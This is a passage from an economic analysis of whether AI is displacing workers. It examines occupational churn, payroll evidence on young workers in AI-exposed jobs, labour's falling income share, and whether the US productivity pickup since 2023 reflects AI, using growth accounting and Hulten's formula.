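Both series show fast change in the mid-20th century and much slower change by the 2000s, but they differ on the late 19th century. Deming and colleagues rank 1880–1900 above every decade of the computer age, but this period covers twenty years because there are no usable records for 1890. ITIF's figure for the same twenty years is 22%, or about 11% a decade, which is less than in the 1980s.

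ITIF's claim that churn reached a historic low after 2010 is also doubtful, because it compares five years with full decades. At the 2010–15 pace, churn for the full decade would have been 12% on the 1950 list, slightly below the 2000s, and 20% on the 2010 list, slightly above the 2000s. The evidence for a large fall in churn between the 1960s and the 2000s is much stronger.

### Why 1990–2017 was calm and what changed afterwards

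Deming and colleagues call 1990–2017 the most stable period in the American labour market's history. The main reason is that the move out of farming had ended. Farming employed more than 40% of American workers in 1880 and about 3% by 1970. According to ITIF, it accounted for a third of all churn in the first decade of the 20th century but less than 3% since the 1970s. Other large shifts also happened only once. Between 1940 and 1970, for example, transport fell from 15% to 8% of jobs as Americans switched from railways to cars.

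Computers also seem to have changed the work within occupations more than the mix of occupations. ITIF cites the economist James Bessen, who found that occupations that used computers grew faster than those that did not, and that computer users took little work from other occupations. What people do at work can therefore change a lot even when this measure shows little disruption.

Churn then rose, and between 2010 and 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. A different survey gives a slightly higher figure for 2010–24. Both periods are longer than a decade, which makes churn look larger, since twelve years of job changes at a steady pace would produce 20% more churn than ten. But churn was very low between 2010 and 2019, so most of the increase must have come in the three years that included the pandemic.

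Deming and colleagues point to several changes that may last longer than the pandemic's effects:

- Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of American employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs in a decade when the economy added more than 19 million.
- Office and administrative jobs lost 22% of their share of employment between 2012 and 2022, after losing 12% in the decade before.
- Science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.
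- Low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning and food preparation, stopped growing after 2010.

Technology probably contributed to the first three. Online shops took business from stores, and Deming and colleagues suspect that software for predicting demand and recommending products helped them. But the decline in retail jobs began long before ChatGPT, and in 2024 the researchers thought it was too early to see any effect of language models on jobs.

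### Job losses at workplaces

Job reallocation measures disruption at workplaces rather than in occupations. It is the sum of the jobs that growing workplaces create and the jobs that shrinking or closing workplaces eliminate. ITIF reports that American workplaces eliminated about 7.5% of all jobs each quarter in the late 1990s, but 5.7% by 2015. Job creation fell over the same period, and the decline occurred in most industries.

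ITIF treats the falling reallocation rate as evidence that jobs have become more secure. That is true for people who have a job, but slower job creation makes it harder for others to find one. The falling rate is also weak evidence against displacement because, as with layoffs, normal job losses are large enough to hide a lot of it. Replacing 2% of workers in a year would add at most half a percentage point to the quarterly job loss rate, much less than the rate has fallen since the 1990s.

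Firms can also change the mix of occupations without eliminating jobs overall. An insurer that replaces retiring clerks with programmers adds to occupational churn but not to job reallocation.

Comparisons with Europe are rougher because the OECD breaks down hours worked by industry, not occupation. The shifts in hours between industries from 2019 to 2024 were modest for a period that included a pandemic, but industry figures miss changes such as a bank replacing tellers with software engineers.

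### Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

The most prominent evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could affect.

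They find no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22–25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

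Firms hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. Workers left their jobs less often than before in both exposed and other occupations. The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, while base pay changed little.

To test whether AI was involved, the researchers used data on how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do a task for them. It did not fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude to learn or to improve their own work. This is some of the better evidence for an effect of AI, because a general slump in hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

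A 19% shortfall is serious for the young people affected but small relative to the whole economy. Workers aged 22–25 are less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would amount to at most 1.2% of all jobs over more than three and a half years, or about 0.3% a year. Young workers also earn less than average, so the effect on national output per hour would be smaller still. Slow productivity growth is therefore not evidence against displacement on this scale.

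### Interest rates, education and remote work

Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation. Its critics note that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher borrowing costs make firms more cautious about hiring, which often hurts inexperienced workers first.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that interest rates affect total employment but doubt that they explain the unusually large fall in entry-level hiring. In their August paper, young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, and 17.8 points lower after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries such as construction, so it may miss the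 effect of higher rates on software companies. But the results are similar without technology firms, and the gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked, so interest rates seem unlikely to be the main cause.

Other explanations are harder to dismiss. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halves to about 9 points, and in an alternative sample it falls to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. The data cannot distinguish between two possible reasons for this. Something else may have reduced demand for young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

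Part of the decline also reverses an earlier boom. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment grew 13 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. The first 13 points of that fall only returned it to its pre-pandemic relative level, so the earlier boom does not explain the remaining 17 or so.

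The most serious doubt is whether the decline is as large nationally as in the ADP sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in the ADP sample was 13.2 points. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points over the same years, and the true figure could be zero. ADP's clients are larger than typical American firms, and the sample includes only firms that survived throughout the period. Work by Tucker, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, does find a similar pattern by age and industry in government administrative data, so the pattern is probably real, though its national size is uncertain.

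Some researchers blame remote work for weaker employment among young people, because it can make beginners harder to train. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and young people's employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change when they made a similar adjustment to payroll data from ADP.

The latest figures on graduates give little support to the fear of mass unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this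 broader rate did not rise significantly either.

This is consistent with the payroll evidence. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed, but still counts towards the shortfall in exposed occupations.

### Evidence from Denmark, France and company executives

If AI is causing the decline, it should appear mainly at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

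Chatbots made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, even for people who used them every day or reported large gains in productivity. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the chatbots' release.

Denmark had the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI as the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers' jobs, or anyone else's, more than other workplaces. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, because it separates firms that adopted the technology from firms that only employ people in exposed occupations.

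This evidence is not conclusive, though. A firm might stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to improve, even if its staff hardly use it yet. A translation agency might lose work because its customers have started using chatbots, whether or not the agency has. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and AI systems have since become able to complete much longer tasks on their own.

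The study shows how firms can adopt AI without reducing employment. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Among all users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some had new work that existed only because of AI, such as checking its output. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Such moves would add to occupational churn, but the workers who made them mostly gained.

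French data from after 2024 are similar. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But fewer contracts have ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and co-authors, in which many executives said their firms had adopted generative AI but few had yet seen much effect on employment or on revenue productivity, which is based on a firm's sales. The survey is useful evidence against large-scale displacement, because executives would know if they had replaced a large part of their workforce. They may not notice smaller changes, especially if their firms simply fill fewer vacancies.

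### Labour's falling share of American income

Workers can also lose out without losing their jobs, if more of the income they help produce goes to profits. In the second quarter of 2026, labour's share of income in the American nonfarm business sector was 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). That was the lowest since the record began in 1947, and down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). At the 2000 share, the same output would have paid workers about 21% more.

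International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports a lower figure of 49.6% for the third quarter. The two figures use different measures, so the three-point gap between them does not show a further fall. The lower figure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. The Bureau's measure covers only business and also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for their work. On the whole-economy measure, 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of national income.

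Most of the fall in the US labour share of national income since 2000 happened before generative AI existed. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) describes a November speech in which Federal Reserve official Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Older kinds of automation probably explain a good part of the earlier decline, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest. The growing market power of large firms and offshoring may explain much of the rest.

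The latest fall is harder to attribute to displacement. Labour's share dropped from 53.7% to 52.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026. For displacement to have caused this, machines would have had to take over about 1.7% of all paid work in three months, or roughly 2.7 million jobs at average pay. The payroll and layoff figures show no sign of job losses close to that scale.

Higher profits are a more likely explanation for the record low labour share. Crosby reports that American corporate profits rose by $401 billion in the second quarter, after rising by $74 billion in the first. Phillips also thinks that workers' bargaining position has weakened markedly over the past five years. AI could still lower labour's share without replacing anyone, if companies that sell chips and computing power earn very high profits and employ few people. The record low is therefore good evidence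 that workers are receiving less of what the economy produces, but not that AI is taking their jobs.

### Whether churn and productivity move together

If productivity growth were a good measure of disruption, the two would rise and fall together. The table compares churn in the American labour market with growth in output per hour. The figures come from Mishel and Bivens, except those in the last row.

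| Period | Occupational churn | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Very high | 3.3% a year (1947–73) |
| 1970s | High on ITIF's measure | 1.5% a year (1973–95) |
| Late 1990s | Low | 3.3% a year (1995–2002) |
| 2007 to the mid-2010s | Low | 1.3% a year (2007–16) |
| 2010–22 | Highest since the 1970s | Slow, apart from a temporary jump in 2020 |

Labour-market churn and productivity growth moved together in the 1950s and 1960s and again after the financial crisis. ITIF concludes that the economy has too little churn and therefore too little productivity growth. But both may have been high after the war partly because farm labourers were moving to factories, where they usually produced more. Those moves added to churn and also raised average output per hour. Once few farm workers were left, more churn of other kinds would not necessarily have had the same effect.

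The late 1990s are a clear exception, because output per hour grew as fast as in the post-war boom while the mix of occupations changed slowly by historical standards. Someone judging disruption by productivity would have expected as much occupational change as in the 1950s and 1960s. However, ITIF's more detailed list shows heavy job losses in shrinking occupations during the 1990s, so the decade was more disruptive for some workers than total churn suggests.

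The years since 2010 are an exception in the other direction, because churn rose sharply but productivity growth did not. The pandemic caused part of this churn, and job changes that happened because people stopped eating in restaurants are not evidence that technology displaced workers. The 1970s are a weaker example. American employment grew by about a quarter in that decade, which inflates ITIF's figure, and Deming and colleagues consider the decade calmer than the three before it.

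These exceptions weaken the inference from slow productivity growth to a calm labour market, but they do less damage to the skeptics' narrower argument that machines cannot have replaced several percent of workers a year. Churn can be high because demand changes or because people move between jobs of similar productivity, and neither has to raise output per hour the way large-scale replacement by much cheaper machines would.

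Job losses and productivity growth are more closely linked within industries than across the whole economy. Deming and colleagues find that from 1970 to the early 2000s, while blue-collar jobs were disappearing, output per hour grew faster in American manufacturing than in the rest of the economy. The same has happened recently in retail, where growth in output per hour has risen to 4–5% a year, compared with about 2% across the economy. Self-checkouts exaggerate the retail figure, however.

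Faster productivity growth in retail has only a small effect on the national figures. If retail accounts for about 6% of output, productivity growth there that is 2.5 percentage points faster than elsewhere adds about 0.15 points to growth in output per hour across the economy. The share of American employment in retail sales work fell by about a quarter in ten years, but someone looking only at national productivity would not have noticed.

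## Whether the American pickup since 2023 comes from technology

American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than its average over the previous two decades, and companies have spent heavily on AI during the same years. If AI caused the pickup, machines may be replacing workers faster than they did in the 2010s, when output per hour grew slowly. But output per hour also rises when firms work their staff harder, or when they let go of people they kept on through a slump.

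### The size of the pickup

According to San Francisco Fed figures in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026. That was one percentage point faster than in 2005–22 but slower than during the computer boom. Growth in total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation, hardly changed.

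| Contribution to growth in output per hour (points a year) | 1996–2004 | 2005–22 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour and utilisation | – | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Labour composition | – | about 0.3 | about 0.5 |
| TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Li reports that investment and utilisation contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their contribution in 2005–22. The labour composition figures are rough because they are what remains after subtraction.

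About 0.6 points of the extra growth since 2023 came from capital and utilisation, and only 0.2 from TFP. During the computer boom of 1996–2004, by contrast, output per hour grew 1.8 points a year faster than in 2005–22, and TFP accounted for 1.5 of those points.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which does not adjust for utilisation, also finds a modest improvement. Its measure of TFP grew by 1.0% a year in 2019–25, compared with 0.6% in 2007–19. But TFP growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and growth in output per hour slowed from 3.0% to 2.2%.

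### The newest figures

Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that the Bureau raised its estimate of annualised growth in output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%, after a large upward revision to GDP. The estimate for growth over the year to that quarter rose from 2.1% to 2.4%. This slightly weakens the argument that machines cannot have replaced 2% of American workers in a year, because replacement on that scale would now leave about 0.4 points of growth to come from everything else, instead of 0.1.

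TFP figures are available only up to the second quarter. The San Francisco Fed breaks down the year to mid-2026 as follows:

| Annualised growth (%) | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| TFP before adjustment | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.1 |
| Utilisation | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| TFP after adjustment | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.4 |

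On these estimates, higher utilisation accounted for about three quarters of the year's growth in output per hour. Firms can ask people to work harder and run machines for longer, but only up to a point, so this source of growth cannot last. Estimates for a single quarter are unreliable, however. For the second quarter of 2026, the San Francisco Fed estimates that output per hour grew 1.2%, while the Bureau estimates 2.1% for a slightly different part of the economy.

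The gains also reached few industries in 2025. Total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries that year, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's report on the Bureau's latest *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* (20 November 2026). The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) showed increases in 13 of 21 industries in 2024, led by retail and agriculture. The two releases group industries differently, so the comparison is rough.

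Output per hour shows a similar pattern. The Bureau's *Productivity News Releases* list gains in 35 of 46 trade industries in 2025, but in only 15 of 30 selected service industries and 41 of 85 manufacturing and mining industries. Wholesalers and shops are not the first places one would expect to see the effects of generative AI. But a count of industries would not show whether a few large ones that use AI heavily made big gains.

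### Brynjolfsson's case for AI

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains from AI had become visible. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) explains that Brynjolfsson relied on a revision to the jobs figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of US job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while early estimates put GDP growth at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase".

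The jobs revision can explain only a little of that growth. It removed 403,000 jobs, or about 0.25% of American employment, so it added roughly a quarter of a point to growth in output per worker. Even that quarter point is uncertain. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) points to a possible fault in the unemployment-insurance reports that the Bureau uses to correct its monthly survey. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give to the survey, but leave them out of these reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. If the number of missing workers grew in 2025, the corrected figures understate growth in hours and overstate growth in productivity.

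Later estimates for 2025 were also weaker. In March 2026 the Bureau estimated that output per hour grew 2.2% for the year, and the San Francisco Fed's August figures show business output growing only 2.2% in the fourth quarter. Productivity growth in 2025 was still good by the standards of the 2010s, but it was higher in 2024, which does not fit well with a take-off in 2025.

Measured TFP growth should rise in the harvest phase, the second stage of the J-curve. But it slowed in 2025 on the Bureau's measure, and adjusted TFP fell over the year to mid-2026. AI investment was also still climbing steeply, as is expected in the first stage. Brynjolfsson cautioned that several more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm a trend. Growth was poor in the first half of 2026 and excellent in the third quarter, so the figures since then neither confirm a trend nor rule one out.

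### Fast growth in the information sector

Better evidence that AI contributed to the pickup comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that output per worker there rose by 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. In the whole economy, it grew by 2.2%, compared with an average of 1.2%.

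The information sector has only 1.8% of American jobs but accounts for about 7% of output, because an information worker produces about four times as much as the average worker in the St. Louis Fed's data. If the sector grew 6 points faster than usual, it would add about 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker, or two fifths of the national pickup in that year. The true share is probably somewhat smaller, because figures at constant prices give too much weight to industries whose prices have fallen.

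Ma quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who drew the same conclusion from slightly different data. Output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown thinks earlier job cuts were probably a correction of over-hiring during the pandemic. But the cuts continued while the industry was booming, so he infers that AI is now contributing a lot to the industry's productivity.

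AI can raise output per worker in this sector in two ways. A software company whose programmers use AI may produce more with fewer people. A data centre owner may fill another building with chips and rent out more computing power with few extra staff. The second is capital deepening, and no worker loses a task to a machine. The sector-wide figures do not separate these two effects or show the large differences within the sector. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour at wired telecommunications companies fell by 10.8% in 2025, the largest drop among the service industries it measures.

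Executives often credit AI as well. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements with investors, even though its effects are not clear in national data. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at American firms and found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply. The executives reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure.

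### Firms shedding workers they had hoarded

In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the economist Philip Luck argues instead that productivity rose after 2022 because American firms did without surplus workers they had kept on in 2020 and 2021. For example, if a factory needs 100 workers but keeps 105 through a slump because it expects orders to recover, output per worker rises by 5% when five leave and are not replaced, even without new technology.

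Luck starts from the growth accounts, in which labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output grew at much the same pace. Luck acknowledges that the same pattern would appear if machines were replacing people, so it does not by itself show that hoarding was the cause. But firms that replace people with machines need more machines, and he finds that growth in capital slowed too.

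Whether capital growth slowed depends on the years compared. In the Bureau's figures, capital input grew by 2.7% in both 2024 and 2025, slightly faster than its 2007–19 average of 2.4%. Growth in hours worked fell from 0.6% a year in 2007–19 to an average of about 0.15% in 2024–25. Capital per hour therefore grew about 0.75 percentage points a year faster than before, and slower growth in hours accounted for 0.45 points of that. This helps explain how Li can find a larger contribution from capital while Luck finds no investment boom behind the pickup.

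Luck then compares industries. He tests six measures of their exposure to AI, including one that draws on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None of them predicts which industries cut back on labour after 2022, or where productivity growth sped up between 2022 and 2024. By contrast, industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 later had the sharpest slowdown in hours, even when he controls for AI exposure.

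This is good evidence that AI was not the main cause of the pickup up to 2024, but weaker evidence that labour hoarding was. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would appear to have hoarded labour that year and then shed it once the figures returned to normal. Such errors could explain part of the link between hoarding and later cutbacks.

Labour hoarding can also raise productivity growth only until firms have used up their spare labour. CSIS puts growth in output per hour at 1.3% a year in 2013–19 and 2.4% a year since 2022. For hoarding to explain all of that difference for three years, firms would have needed to start with over 3% more labour than they could use, which is a lot, though not impossible. Each further year of growth at 2.4% would require another 1.1% of spare labour, so the 2.4% growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 makes it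 harder to explain the pickup by hoarding alone.

### Comparisons with the 1990s

Luck of CSIS also thinks the pickup looks more like the recovery after the 2009 recession than like the internet boom. Output grew by about 5% a year in 1995–2000, well above its usual 3%, whereas recent growth has been ordinary. After 2009, productivity jumped because firms cut labour faster than output fell. Luck also rejects the comparison with 1987–95, just before the boom, when personal computers were already common in offices but productivity growth was still slow. Hours worked were rising then, and Luck writes that they are now falling.

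The Bureau's figures suggest that hours have been almost flat, falling 0.1% in 2024 and rising 0.4% in 2025. In the 1990s, hours grew by 1.7% a year, which raised output growth regardless of technology. Comparing output growth now with that of the late 1990s therefore puts too much weight on total output. With hours almost flat, output could grow as fast as it did in the late 1990s only if productivity grew far faster than it did then.

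Hours can also grow slowly without firms wanting fewer workers. Li notes that unemployment was 4.1% in July 2026 and had stayed near that level since late 2024, even as job growth declined, and infers that the supply of workers and the demand for them slowed together. Tighter immigration policy, for example, would reduce the growth in hours even if no firm replaced workers or let go of ones it had hoarded.

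### Whether the pickup came too early for AI

The timing of the pickup makes several economists doubt that AI started it. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson dates faster growth to the middle of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. AI investment was still very small relative to the economy. He notes that Americans had been starting more businesses and changing jobs more often since the pandemic, which fits the timing of the pickup better.

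Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board similarly conclude in a November 2026 paper that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter. A July 2026 Federal Reserve staff note also finds "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in output and labour-market data, in contrast to the large reaction in financial markets.

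According to the Bureau's capital figures, computers, communications equipment and similar hardware contributed 0.3 percentage points to the growth of private capital in 2024, and that contribution had fallen for two years in a row. The boom in AI hardware therefore came too late to explain faster productivity growth in 2023 or most of 2024.

The timing does not rule out a contribution from AI since then. Suppose new businesses and the release of hoarded workers together raised growth by 1 percentage point in 2023, then both effects faded as AI began to add the same amount. Growth would look steady even though its cause had changed. Syverson accepts that AI may be contributing by now, and thinks this becomes more plausible the longer fast growth lasts.

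### Why comparisons between industries disagree

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have sped up more in industries that use AI heavily than in the rest. Syverson and Li test this with US Census Bureau surveys of AI use, and CSIS uses its exposure measures.

| Test | Years compared | Measure of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | 2019–25 with 2007–19 | Share of firms using AI, weighted by employment | Positive link, but chance could explain it |
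| Li | 2024–25 with 2006–19 | Census survey of AI use | No general link |
| CSIS | After 2022, with productivity data to 2024 | Six measures of exposure | No link |

The choice of years matters a great deal because Syverson's later period includes 2020–22, when hardly any firm used generative AI. Suppose productivity in an industry grew by 1% a year before 2019, by 3% in 2020–22 and by 1% again in 2023–25. On Syverson's dates, growth averages 2% after 2019, a speed-up of one point, but on Li's dates there is no speed-up. Finance, information and professional services, which use AI the most, are industries where many people could easily work from home during the pandemic, so gains from that period would make AI look more effective than it was.

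Li's dates fit the spread of AI better, but her later period is only two years long, so one unusual year makes up half of it. Industry figures are also often revised. Her test ends in 2025, so it leaves out half of the year in which output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7%.

Syverson's results also depend on retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot although few retailers use AI. When he leaves retail out, the link between AI use and faster productivity growth becomes more than twice as strong and is much less likely to be due to chance. He is right to warn that ignoring an inconvenient industry puts him on "thin statistical ice", because the retail gains do not look like a fluke. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2025) reports that retail output per hour grew by 4.6% in 2024, and the 2026 edition shows a further 2.9% in 2025. Output grew in both years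 while hours fell. These gains suggest that something other than recent AI can raise productivity quickly.

Li's comparison offers only weak support for the AI explanation. Of the four industries that use AI most, only professional services increased their contribution to growth, though that increase was the largest of any industry. The contributions of information, finance and education did not increase.

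Both tests also measure how much each industry adds to national growth, which depends on the industry's size as well as its productivity growth. Syverson multiplies an industry's productivity growth by its share of hours worked. If the information industry's share of hours is about 1.8%, the same as its share of jobs, a 6-point rise in its productivity growth adds only 0.1 points on this measure. An industry with 15% of hours would add more with a 1-point rise. Weighting by output instead would raise the information industry's contribution to about 0.4 points. A test weighted by hours can therefore largely miss a surge in the industry where AI seems most likely to have had an effect.

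None of these tests finds a clear effect of AI up to 2025. They cover only broad industries over a few years, so they could easily miss an effect of one or two tenths of a percentage point on national growth. But an effect large enough to explain the whole pickup should have been visible.

### How likely a new era of fast growth is

Whatever the cause, the pickup may or may not last. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed estimate this with a regime-switching model, which assumes that the economy alternates between long periods of high and low average growth:

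growth in a quarter = average for the current regime + temporary noise

The regime can't be observed directly, so the model calculates the probability that the economy is in the high-growth one. It first uses past data to estimate average growth in each regime, the size of the noise and how often regimes change. Each new quarter of data then changes the probability according to how well it fits each regime.

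A simplified example shows why this takes so long. Suppose growth averages 3% in the high regime and 1.5% in the low one, but quarterly figures typically fall 3 points above or below the average. Before any new data, the chance of being in the high regime is 20%, or odds of 0.25. Growth then averages 2.5% for three years. Because quarterly figures vary so much, that average is only about 1.65 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one, assuming the regime does not change during that time. The odds rise to 0.41, which is a chance of 29%.

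With data up to the end of 2025, the San Francisco Fed's model gives a 57% chance of a high-growth regime using output per hour, but only 21% using adjusted TFP. The researchers give more weight to TFP as a guide to long-run growth and do not think either figure settles the question. Adjusted TFP has since fallen for two quarters, which would probably lower the 21% figure, while the strong third quarter would tend to raise the 57% figure.

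The two measures gave similar results for the computer boom, but those results rely partly on hindsight. The model's estimate for each quarter also uses data from later quarters, so fast growth in 1999 raises the estimated probability of a boom in 1996. When the researchers reran the model with data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising, and the one based on output per hour was higher, as it is now. Neither showed with any certainty that a boom was under way. The uncertainty at the time was even greater, because the test uses revised figures that nobody had in 1997.

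The researchers take this as a reason for cautious optimism. The parallel shows that a boom can begin with an unclear signal, but they chose a year they knew came just before rapid growth. The same signal may also have appeared at times when no boom followed. A useful check would be to run the model with data that stop in 2010, after the brief jump in productivity that CSIS describes. If the probabilities had also risen then, the resemblance to 1997 would be much weaker evidence of a boom.

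### What the gap between the two measures shows about displacement

Since 2023, growth in output per hour has increased by one percentage point, while TFP growth has increased by only 0.2 points. So-so automation could explain this gap, because it raises output per hour but hardly affects TFP. But better equipment that helps people in their jobs, harder work by existing staff or slower growth of the workforce would also produce it. We therefore cannot conclude from the gap that displacement has increased.

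Displacement might explain at most about half a point a year of the pickup. This limit excludes higher utilisation and a more skilled or experienced workforce, which are not displacement. On the Bureau's figures, capital per hour contributed about 0.3 points a year more in 2024–25 than in 2007–19. Adding the 0.2 points from TFP gives about half a point. If extra displacement caused all of it, and the people affected found jobs of average productivity, or none, machines would be replacing an additional 0.5% of workers a year, or about 800,000 people. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of accounts and assumes that other influences on productivity did not change. The number of workers would be higher if those displaced moved into much less productive jobs.

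The true number is probably well below that. More than half of the increase in capital per hour came from slower growth in hours, which immigration policy and the release of hoarded workers can also explain. Baslandze and colleagues find that firms' gains from AI seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than cost cutting. Such gains can raise output per hour without staff cuts.

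Weak TFP growth suggests that firms have not yet replaced people on a large scale with far cheaper machines. It provides little evidence about replacement on a smaller scale. If machines took over the work of 1% of workers each year at half the cost, TFP growth would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. The measured increase is 0.2 points, and the difference is too small to be meaningful, especially if firms are also building assets that the accounts leave out.

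The third quarter of 2026 shows the same difficulty. Reuters suggests that surging productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while GDP grew strongly. Weak hiring could also have raised productivity, if firms that were short of workers or reluctant to hire got more out of the staff they had. If so, the San Francisco Fed's adjustment should attribute much of the quarter's productivity growth to utilisation.

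## How much productivity growth a large AI disruption would produce

American TFP has grown by about 0.7% a year since 2023. This growth rate puts a rough limit on how much work machines can have taken over, because under Hulten's formula the TFP gain from automation equals the automated tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving.

### Running Hulten's formula backwards

Dividing both sides of the formula by the cost saving gives

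share of GDP in newly automated tasks each year ≈ TFP growth due to automation ÷ average cost saving

If all of the 0.7% came from automation and the machines cut costs by 30%, they took over tasks worth 2.3% of GDP a year. With savings of 15%, the figure is 4.7%. The table converts these figures into numbers of workers on average pay, assuming labour receives two thirds of income. The last column shows how much output per hour would rise if the displaced workers found jobs in which they added as much to output as they used to earn.

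| Average cost saving | Tasks taken over each year (% of GDP) | Workers displaced each year (%) | Added growth in output per hour (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

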